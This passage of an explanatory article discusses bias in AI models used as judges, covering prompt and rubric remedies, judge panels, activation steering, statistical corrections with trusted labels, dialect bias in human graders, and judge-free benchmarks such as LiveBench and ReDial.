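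The judge can also critique its own verdict for a named bias and then decide again. This improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias that Yin and colleagues tested, and it raised Gemma's accuracy on the length test from 76.4% to 91.6%. On fake citations, self-critique corrected 28 of Opus's 106 mistakes, while a warning corrected 62. When critiquing itself, Opus often recognised that a citation was fake but still labelled its verdict unbiased. Opus's accuracy on the length test rose by 4.6 points when the prompt named the bias, but by only 0.8 points when it asked about "any systematic bias".

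None of these tests involved dialect, and naming a dialect can backfire, as it did when Kondapally and colleagues had models rate two versions of a tweet together. When the models rated each version separately, naming the dialect left little difference in their confidence about the two.

General rewording of a judge's prompt is unlikely to reduce its bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried two shorter reviewing prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the confident version of a paper the higher score more than seven times as often as the cautious version. Neither prompt mentioned confidence, so a specific warning about it might do better.

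### Separate criteria and reasoning first

A rubric can score clarity separately so that the evaluator can leave that score out of the total. But style may still affect the judge's other scores, as it did when the AI reviewers gave confident papers higher marks for soundness. A rubric can also make the judge overlook merits that the rubric doesn't list.

Soumik tested a rubric with five criteria on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The change in agreement with human labels ranged from −1.0 to +2.2 points across five judges, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The judges still chose the overall winner, and their choice didn't have to match their scores on the criteria. Having a program add up the scores and pick the winner would prevent this, but Soumik didn't test that.

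Asking for reasoning before the verdict makes the judge discuss the content first. On Soumik's scale, where 0 means no preference, this cut the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning first barely changed GPT-4.1's penalty for negative cues, which was 0.35 points with reasoning and 0.36 without under their strict grading prompt.

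### Swapping the order of the answers

The evaluator can run each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce only ties, so its position bias can't favour either model. A judge that always picks the answer formatted in markdown will give the same verdict both times, so swapping won't affect that bias. Running each comparison twice also doubles the compute needed for judging.

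Calling every conflict a tie can also discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, swapping lowered the accuracy of all five of Soumik's judges. GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. If a benchmark has no true ties, it's better to send conflicting verdicts to a person, or to give each answer half a win when the aim is only to rank models.

### Soumik's comparison of remedies

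Soumik's strongest method on MT-Bench combined a rubric, reasoning and swapping, and used two calls per comparison. The table shows percent agreement with the benchmark's labels, and the preference for longer answers on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Judge | MT-Bench, simple prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, simple prompt | LLMBar, combined | Length preference, simple prompt | Length preference, combined |
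|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

On MT-Bench, agreement rose by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but only the gains for Claude and Flash remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Agreement barely changed for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Claude started with the lowest agreement, so it had the most room to improve.

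Some of the improvement may come from judges declaring more ties. People called 24% of these comparisons ties, while Flash did so for 4% under the simple prompt and 16% under the combined method. Claude's gain must have another cause, since its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%. On LLMBar, the extra ties were always wrong, and Llama lost 13 points. Reasoning alone was safer for that kind of material. It raised Claude's accuracy to 87%, and no judge did worse with it than with the simple prompt.

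A judge's agreement can rise without its bias falling. When Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. Each judge's change in length preference is uncertain, but four of the five judges moved toward longer answers.

Average agreement is even less informative about groups of writers. Suppose 90% of answers are in standard English and 10% are in a dialect, and a judge correctly assesses 70% of the standard English answers and 60% of the dialect answers, for an overall accuracy of 69%. If a new prompt raises accuracy to 80% for standard English and changes nothing for the dialect, overall accuracy rises to 78%, but the gap between the groups doubles from 10 to 20 points. MT-Bench's answers all came from models, so Soumik's results can't show whether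 any gap between human groups narrowed.

### Panels of judges

A panel takes a majority vote among judges from different companies. This should reduce any bias that only one judge has, such as a preference for answers from its own model, but it can't remove a bias that most of the judges share. All six AI reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues favoured confident papers, so a panel of them would too.

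Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 on the main dataset. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

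n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2,

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Five judges were already worth 1.96 votes, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

The panel was 72.0% accurate on that dataset, and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli explains that the original case for panels, made by Verga and colleagues in 2024, looked stronger partly because it compared panels with the average judge. That comparison is still relevant to an evaluator who has no trusted labels and so can't tell which judge is best. With labels, it's usually cheaper to find the best judge and use it alone.

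Unanimous votes are also less reliable than they seem. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer helps when a judge might accept a fluent but wrong answer, as GPT-4 did in the small maths test by Zheng and colleagues. The main drawback is that someone has to write and check a reference for every question, although each one can then be used to judge any number of answers.

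Reference answers work best against biases that lead the judge to accept wrong answers. They do little to reduce bias over tone or dialect when the rubric also awards points for explanation. They can also make a judge reject valid work that uses a different method. If the reference proves a theorem by induction, the judge may mark down a correct proof by contradiction for missing the induction step. Supplying several solutions, or only the final result, reduces this risk.

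### Rewriting answers into one style

Style normalisation removes the stylistic feature that biases the judge before the judge sees the text. The simplest version is a program that strips out bold type, headings and bullet points without changing any words. Soumik recommends normalising formatting but didn't test the effect. *SGHA* (2026), a paper on generating research problems, puts every proposal into the same template and hides which system wrote it. It marks sections that a system didn't produce as missing, because filling them in would improve a weak proposal.

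Templates don't change the wording, so removing dialect or informality requires a model to rewrite the text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes a prompt for restating two answers in the same style, with the essential part of each between tags. The text outside the tags must be identical in both answers, and the model has to check that this text doesn't give away the answer. This method suits short factual answers, but the wording and argument of an essay are too closely connected to separate this way.

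Rewriting the text a judge reads can reduce a bias without eliminating it. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote competing answers in the same humorous style. The self-preference score fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for the 7B version. Since the rewritten answers shared a style, their content may explain some of the remaining preference. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) cites work in which large performance gaps remained after dialect prompts were translated into standard English. That work tested models answering questions, but a judge could have the same problem if the translation loses part of the meaning.

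The rewriting model can also repair a weak argument or drop an important qualification, and it may make these changes more often for one group of writers. An evaluator should run the model on both versions of some matched pairs and have a person compare the results with the originals. Rewriting is unsuitable when the judge is supposed to score style, as in a writing exam.

### Changing the judge's internal activity

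Xu and colleagues looked for bias inside the judge. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for the same answer with and without a cue such as "[citation needed]". They used the differences to estimate a direction, meaning a pattern of changes across the numbers that tends to accompany a biased score. They could then shift the activations at one layer:

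new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Adding the direction to ordinary answers changed their scores much as the cue did. Random changes of the same size had 6 to 11 times less effect on average, which is good evidence that the direction influences scores. Subtracting the direction from answers with a cue moved their scores back toward the originals. For three cues on Llama 3.1 8B, this removed 52% to 62% of the difference, while rewriting the text to take out the cue removed only 9% to 15%.

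The direction can also help detect biased verdicts. A simple formula based on the activations predicted when a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in its training, the formula had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen affected verdict as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaffected one 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A language model that read only the text had an AUC of 0.63. An evaluator could use such a detector to send suspicious verdicts to a person.

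Xu and colleagues present the intervention as a way to study causes, not as a finished remedy. It requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial judges don't have, and they tested it on only three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each bias has its own direction, and directions only partly match between models. The repair experiments also used answers already known to have lost at least two points, but in practice an evaluator wouldn't know which answers to repair. After the repair, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.67 to 0.83, so many answers were still out of order. The study covered tone and length, but not dialect or informal English.

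### Testing whether a remedy worked

Whatever the remedy, the evaluator should rerun the matched pairs under the old and new setups, using pairs that played no part in designing the change. Suppose formal answers average 7.0 and informal ones 6.5 under the old prompt, and a new prompt raises them to 7.6 and 7.1. Informal writers get higher scores, but the penalty is still half a point. The dialect instructions tested by Siedahmed and colleagues likewise raised scores for both versions. The quantity to report is

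reduction in bias = old gap − new gap.

If the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.35, the reduction is 0.15. If the reduction has a standard deviation of 1.2 across 200 pairs, its standard error is 1.2 / √200 = 0.085. The 95% interval then runs from −0.02 to 0.32, which includes zero, so the remedy may have done nothing. The evaluator should also recount pass or fail decisions, because a general rise in scores can move many answers past a fixed cutoff without making the judge fairer.

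The test also needs pairs in which one version contains a real mistake. If the judge no longer scores those versions lower under the new setup, the change has removed the bias by making the judge less able to tell good work from bad.

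## Correcting a judge's scores with a sample of trusted labels

Some bias usually remains after changes to a judge's prompt or setup. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can use those error rates and the judge's scores to better estimate averages, such as the share of a group's answers that deserve to pass. Measuring the error rates requires a calibration set, a sample of answers that have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label. The method can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

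### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly correct answers it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of truly wrong answers it fails. Youden's J combines them:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0.

Let θ be the share of answers that are truly correct. The judge passes a share q1 of these, and it also passes a share 1 − q0 of the wrong answers. Its reported pass rate is therefore

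p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives the true pass rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. In their main example, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, so the judge overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any above it. If one model is right 40% of the time and another 90%, this judge reports pass rates of 54% and 84%. The true difference of 50 points shrinks to 30 because the judge's errors multiply every difference by J, which is 0.6 here.

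### Two groups with different error rates

Suppose two groups of students both truly pass 70% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for group A and 0.85 for group B, so it fails good work from group B three times as often. Its specificity is 0.90 for group A and 0.92 for group B. The table shows the pass rates before and after correction.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
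| Judge's raw pass rate | 69.5% | 61.9% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Both corrected with the average rates (0.90 and 0.91) | 74.7% | 65.3% | 9.4 points |
| Both corrected with group A's rates | 70.0% | 61.1% | 8.9 points |

Correcting each group with its own error rates removes the false gap, but sharing one set of rates makes it wider. When both groups share the same rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference:

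corrected gap = raw gap / J = 7.6 / 0.81 = 9.4 points

Dividing by J is right when the gap reflects a real difference in quality, because it undoes the shrinkage. Here the gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, so dividing by J enlarges that error.

Correcting each group's scores separately also requires knowing who belongs to each group. Some researchers have a model guess this from names. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) explains that treating the most likely guess as fact mixes the groups, which shrinks the measured difference between them. With more than two groups, the measured difference can be too large or too small.

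Even a perfect correction of the averages leaves individual students with the wrong grade. In this example, 11% of the fails in group A go to good answers, compared with 28% in group B. If the grades matter to the students, a person should review the fails as well.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the trusted labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

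estimate = mean trusted label + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled answers − judge's mean on the labelled answers)

Suppose an evaluator has trusted labels for 200 randomly chosen answers from group B, and 68% of them pass. The judge passes 60% of the same 200 answers and 61.9% of the group's other answers. The labelled sample was apparently a little weaker than the rest, so the estimate should be higher than 68%. With λ = 1, the full 1.9-point difference is added, giving 68 + 1.9 = 69.9%.

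The weight λ sets how far to trust the judge. The most precise choice is roughly

λ = θ(1 − θ) × J / (p(1 − p)),

reduced slightly when the labelled answers are a sizeable share of the total. For group B, with one answer in ten labelled, it comes to about 0.6. The estimate is then 68 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 69.1%. A version called PPI++ estimates λ from the data. If the judge is useless, J is zero, λ is also zero, and the estimate falls back on the trusted labels alone.

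*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Prediction-powered inference also works directly on scores from 1 to 10, whereas the Rogan–Gladen approach would require estimating 100 probabilities, one for each combination of true and awarded score.

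The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which is that its calibration set can have a different pass rate from the answers under evaluation. Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled answers to be a random sample of those answers. Lee and colleagues showed in a simulation that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the pass rates differ, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

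That condition often fails when the calibration set is harder than the real material. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the published counts give a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%. On 550 responses that Crayton chose mainly for their difficulty, sensitivity was 66% and specificity 86%. An evaluator who labels only disputed or difficult answers learns a lot about how the judge fails, but shouldn't use those error rates to correct its scores on ordinary answers.

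### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, so the corrected score is less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²,

where n is the number of answers with only the judge's verdict, m0 is the number of truly wrong answers in the calibration set, and m1 is the number of truly correct ones. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers. The other two shrink only with more trusted labels.

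In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels, ordinary confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few pass rates. The new intervals contained it about as often as intended, 95% of the time.

The division by J² makes a weak judge's scores hard to correct. With a J of 0.85, an error of one point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of 1.2 points in the corrected score, and with a J of 0.1 it becomes 10 points. A low J also means the error rates are closer to 50%, where they are hardest to estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a fall in J from 0.8 to 0.4 means the evaluator needs about nine times as many calibration labels for the same precision.

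It can then be better to ignore the judge and average the trusted labels. Lee and colleagues compared this with correcting the judge's scores, using seven judges and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The labels alone gave the lower variance for every judge, including Claude Opus 4.6. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction gave the lower variance even with the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their formula implies that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above 0.71 for the correction to have the lower variance, even in the most favourable case. PPI++ mostly avoids this problem because it combines the labels with the judge's scores and gives a poor judge little weight.

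### When a shared correction reverses a comparison

Trusted labels are expensive, so a developer comparing a new model with an existing one might measure the judge's error rates on the existing model and reuse them for the new one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

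The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. In the last two rows, each model has its own calibration labels.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
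| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the judge's raw scores put it well behind. The shared correction kept the wrong sign and more than doubled the error. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, as in the two-group example. Some of the judge's apparent errors may come from the study design, because the judge assessed the reasoning while the label recorded only the final answer. The judge would therefore appear less accurate on a model that gives right answers with thin explanations.

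Correcting with separate error rates no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but J was near zero, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Results were similar with a second judge, but both judges used the same random split of the questions, so one unrepresentative calibration set could explain both overestimates.

The maths result shows that sharing error rates between models can mislead in borderline cases. J was moderate for both models, at 0.40 and 0.52, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J, with intervals, but considers a small difference necessary, not sufficient, for sharing error rates safely.

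Fiedler compared AI models, so applying the result to writers with different dialects or first languages is an inference. It relies on the same algebra, which applies whenever the judge's error rates differ between the things being compared. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar extension, with separate error rates for short and long answers. Crayton found the same problem when comparing prompts. On 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points with an automatic scorer, but 2.3 points when a second model rated every response.

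### How many labels each group needs

The number depends on how small a gap the evaluator needs to detect. Suppose each group in the earlier example has 2,000 answers, with trusted labels for a random 200. These are the 95% margins of error for the gap between the groups:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±9.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±8.2 points |
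| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±6.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±6.0 points |

The raw judge scores have a margin of only 2.9 points, but they centre on a false gap of 7.6 points. To reduce the corrected margin to 3 points, the evaluator would need to label about 1,500 of the 2,000 answers in each group. If each group had 20,000 answers, about 720 labels would be enough.

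*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 labels per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. These numbers are meant to keep the statistics reliable rather than precise. In this example, 30 labels per group would give a margin of about 14 points.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels can bring an interval's total width below 10 percentage points. Their figures for that case imply a true pass rate of zero, so they cut off about half of the interval because it falls below zero. If the same judge passed 70% of answers, their variance formula gives a width of about 16 points with 200 labels, and an evaluator would need roughly 540 labels to reach 10 points.

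Arawjo also gives a formula for how much the judge adds:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/answers))

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. It is 0.72 for group A and 0.53 for group B, so 200 labels give the precision of about 560 in group A but only 380 in group B. The group the judge treats worse therefore needs more labels for the same precision. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

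Showing that the judge's error rates are the same for both groups usually takes more labels than correcting each group's scores separately. Crayton estimates that it takes about 292 wrong answers per group to detect a 10-point difference in how often a scorer passes them, when those rates are around 20% to 30%. If 30% of answers are wrong, an evaluator would need to label about 970 answers per group to find that many.

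Crayton tried a separate correction with 48 labels per prompt, which was too few. The correction reduced an 11.3-point difference to 3.2 points, so it overshot the 7.0 points found using the second model's ratings. The interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so even the direction of the difference was uncertain.

Whatever the number of labelled answers, the evaluator should draw them at random within each group and should not use them to adjust the judge's prompt. A judge tuned on these answers will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

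High agreement with people doesn't remove the need for a correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, which many researchers would call almost perfect. About 37% of the time, tests on its raw scores still found a difference that didn't exist.

### Who supplies the trusted labels

The correction moves the judge's average toward the labels, so any bias in the labels becomes part of the result. Suppose experts and a fair judge would both pass 70% of a group's answers, but the graders who supply the labels pass only 65% because they dislike the group's dialect. The correction counts the 5-point difference as the judge's error and lowers the group's score to 65%.

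Human graders mark down dialect. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, inserted essays into a real writing exam that university students in Georgia had to pass. The essays differed only in their errors, which were typical of African American English, of people learning English or of standard English speakers. Raters who didn't know about the experiment gave 358 ratings, and they were harsher on the African American features and lenient toward the learners' errors. Their instructions told them to consider mechanics, so some penalty for errors was legitimate, but it should not have depended on which group the errors were typical of. Siedahmed and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which human graders penalised African American grammar more heavily than bad writing.

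The evidence on non-native writing is mixed. Johnson and VanBrackle cite two studies in which raters reacted more negatively to errors typical of second-language writers, and two in which raters made allowances for them or were harder on native speakers who "should know better". *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which scholars rated abstracts. The results suggested that scholars rated scientific quality lower when the English was non-standard, but the effect was statistically inconclusive.

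Graders can also react to who they think wrote the text. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, in Education Next, describes its author's experiment, in which teachers graded identical second-grade writing samples, one presented as a Black student's work. According to The Hechinger Report, about 1,500 teachers took part, each saw only one version, and on average they were biased against Black boys. The article in Education Next recommends a standardised grading rubric to reduce the effect.

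The choice of graders may matter less for some tasks. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of people from different demographic groups on three datasets. The model's error rate was fairly similar across groups, and none of 21 tests showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was on one dataset, where the model disagreed with Black evaluators on 38% of labels and with other ethnic groups on 23% to 30%.

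An evaluator can test the graders the same way as the judge, by mixing matched pairs into their work and giving the two versions to different people. If the graders mark down the dialect version, the evaluator should retrain or replace them before using their labels. Where a question has a definite answer, an answer key or a program's tests can supply the labels instead. These labels can also be wrong, but the writer's dialect affects them only if the software fails to recognise an answer because of its phrasing.

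## Building an evaluation that needs no judge

An evaluation needs no judge if a program can check the result of every task. The program can compare an answer with a key, check whether a response followed an instruction, run tests on code, check for a change in a simulated environment, verify a formal proof, or compare a forecast with what happened. The designer has to choose or rewrite tasks so that a program can check them, and drop the tasks for which this is impossible.

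### Answer keys

The evaluator writes questions that each have one correct answer, tells the model how to format its answer, and has a program compare that answer with an answer key. For example, if a school trip costs $300, the school pays half, and John has $50, the key for how much he still needs is 100. Answers with decimals need a tolerance, so that 3.33 matches 10/3. Answer keys suit maths, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. They cost little when an exam already exists, but much more when experts have to write the questions.

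Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to match, but guessing hides part of any difference. If a model knows 80% of the answers when the questions are in one dialect and 70% in another, and guesses among four options on the rest, it will score 85% and 77.5%, which shrinks the true gap of 10 points to 7.5.

Designers can often produce an answer key with little work by starting from the answer. For the benchmark LiveBench, White and colleagues inserted typos into clean abstracts and asked models to restore the originals. They also generated random functions, differentiated them, and asked for the integral of the result. Another task asked models to reorder the shuffled sentences of a film's plot. This is a little riskier because a plot may have more than one sensible order.

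### Instructions a program can check

Some instructions can be checked automatically even when the task has no single right answer. An evaluator might ask for an article summary of at most 120 words that avoids the word "crisis" and ends with "More tomorrow." A few lines of code can check all three conditions. These checks measure whether a model follows instructions, which matters when other software has to use the output. They take little time to write and work with any article.

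IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, popularised this method with 25 kinds of instruction, such as "write more than 300 words". White and colleagues kept the 16 they considered realistic and dropped others, such as a ban on commas. They asked models to summarise, simplify, paraphrase or write a story based on a news article while following several randomly chosen instructions. The score depends only on whether the model follows those instructions, so a summary that gets the article wrong can still earn full marks.

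Instruction following is partly separate from general ability. In LiveBench's 2024 results, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on instruction following (78.8 against 74.6) but much lower overall (47.6 against 64.7).

A fixed list of instructions is also easy to train for. In 2025, the research institute Ai2 released a successor, IFBench, with 58 new constraints because it found that models had learned the familiar ones without becoming equally good at others. An evaluator who uses IFEval today should treat a high score as a minimum requirement and write new instructions based on what the product's users ask for.

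### Software tests and simulated environments

The evaluator tests code by running the model's program on inputs with known outputs, in an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. One problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks from OpenAI, asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The correct output is False for the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] with a threshold of 0.5, and True for [1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0] with a threshold of 0.3.

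A function that compared only neighbours in the list would pass both of these tests. Adding a test with the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a threshold of 0.5 would expose the error, because the two close numbers are not next to each other. Most of the work in this method is thinking of such cases, and gaps and mistakes are common enough that the tests themselves need checking. Tests can measure whether code works, how fast it runs and how much memory it uses, but not whether another programmer could maintain it.

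A simulated environment extends the idea to AI agents, which act through software instead of just writing an answer. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel one order and refund the original card. The evaluator gives the agent a copy of a shop's database, lets it work, and then checks the database. The agent passes if it cancelled that order, issued one refund of the right amount and changed nothing else. Its messages don't affect the result, so an agent that was rude to the customer could still pass.

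The final state can reveal harmful side effects as well as failures, but only if the evaluator checks for them. The environment is often the most expensive part to build, because it has to behave like the real software, reset perfectly between runs and allow for every acceptable way of finishing the task.

### Formal proofs

For a machine-checked proof, an expert states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof, and a program accepts or rejects it. The theorem could be as simple as "the sum of two even numbers is even". The evaluator also has to confirm that the model didn't change the theorem or add assumptions. The method tests whether an argument is valid, but the model has to write Lean as well as reason, and someone has to translate each theorem correctly.

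To test models on olympiad proofs without a judge, White and colleagues removed 10%, 50% or 80% of the formulas from a published proof, listed them in scrambled order and asked models to put them back. A program measures how far the model's order is from the original. The team had considered having a model translate ordinary proofs into Lean, but nothing would guarantee that the translation was correct. Across 34 models, the average score fell from 57 with 10% of the formulas removed to 19 with 80% removed. The task tests whether a model can follow a proof, which is easier than finding one.

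### Forecasts

Forecasts have no answer when the model makes them, but events later supply one. The evaluator writes a question with a deadline and names the source that will settle it, such as "Will the central bank's website announce a rate cut by 31 March?" The model gives a probability. The Brier score is then

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the bank cuts rates and 0.64 if it doesn't.

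A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has a worse expected score of 0.20. The method therefore tests both what a model can predict and whether its confidence is justified. Questions are easy to write, but the evaluator has to wait for the results and needs many questions, because a single outcome depends heavily on luck. Using past events avoids the wait, but the model may have seen the outcomes in training or be able to look them up.

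### LiveBench as a complete design

LiveBench combines several of these labels. By late 2024 it had 1,000 questions across 18 tasks in maths, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. White and colleagues built it to avoid judges' mistakes and the risk that models may have seen a published benchmark's answers during training.

To limit memorisation, the benchmark uses questions from recent competitions, papers, news articles and datasets. About a sixth of them were planned to be replaced in each monthly update, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks so that the benchmark gets harder as models improve. New questions stay private for a month. After each of the first two updates, the ranking of models was almost identical to the one before, with a correlation above 0.997. This suggests that the new questions measured much the same abilities as the old ones.

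The researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge on some of the same material. Without an answer key, it wrongly graded between 10% and 46% of the answers in hard maths and logic tasks. On one school maths competition, Claude 3 Opus got 56% right and GPT-4 Turbo got 54%, but GPT-4 Turbo gave itself 64% and Claude 43%. The test was small, and newer judges would probably make fewer mistakes because they can solve many such problems themselves. An answer key avoids these mistakes without depending on the judge's ability.

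To avoid needing a judge, LiveBench leaves out tasks without a definite answer, such as writing a travel guide, and replaces proof writing with the formula puzzle. A high LiveBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model writes or advises.

Scores have risen a lot since 2024, when o1-preview led with 64.7%. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper, a website that lists models' scores and prices, showed GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 80%. But its list isn't a reliable ranking. It puts o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, first, which suggests that it mixes scores from different versions of the benchmark. Because the questions change between releases, two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same release.

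Other benchmarks take the same approach. LiveMathematicianBench publishes new multiple-choice questions each month, based on theorems in recent research papers. Even research-level maths can have an answer key if the task is to recognise a correct statement rather than prove it.

### Comparing groups with ReDial

Verifiable labels are particularly useful for testing whether a chatbot serves two groups of people equally well. A judge that reacts to dialect, as some reward models do, could distort this comparison, but a program that only checks whether the chatbot's number matches the correct one can't.

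*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReDial, a benchmark built on this principle. It pairs 1,216 problems in Standard English with versions in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The problems come from seven existing benchmarks and cover algorithms, maths, logic and planning. The question in the school-trip problem begins "How much money John be missin'" in the AAVE version, and the answer is 100 in both versions.

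Thirteen AAVE speakers rewrote the problems, including people with computer science backgrounds for the coding tasks. They could change the phrasing but had to keep numbers, units, names and function names. A second AAVE speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and people who didn't speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then looked for mismatches, but a person made the final decision on anything it flagged. Software tests graded the code, and a program compared the other answers with an answer key.

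Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024. These are the average percentages of correct answers when the models received the problem without further prompting:

| Task | Standard English | AAVE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 63.2 | 56.3 | 6.9 |
| Maths | 76.8 | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Logic | 62.2 | 56.4 | 5.8 |
| Planning | 30.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 |
| All | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

The published averages have the maths and logic labels swapped, so the table uses the detailed results. Every model was less accurate overall in AAVE, and the difference was significant for all but Llama 3 8B. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%.

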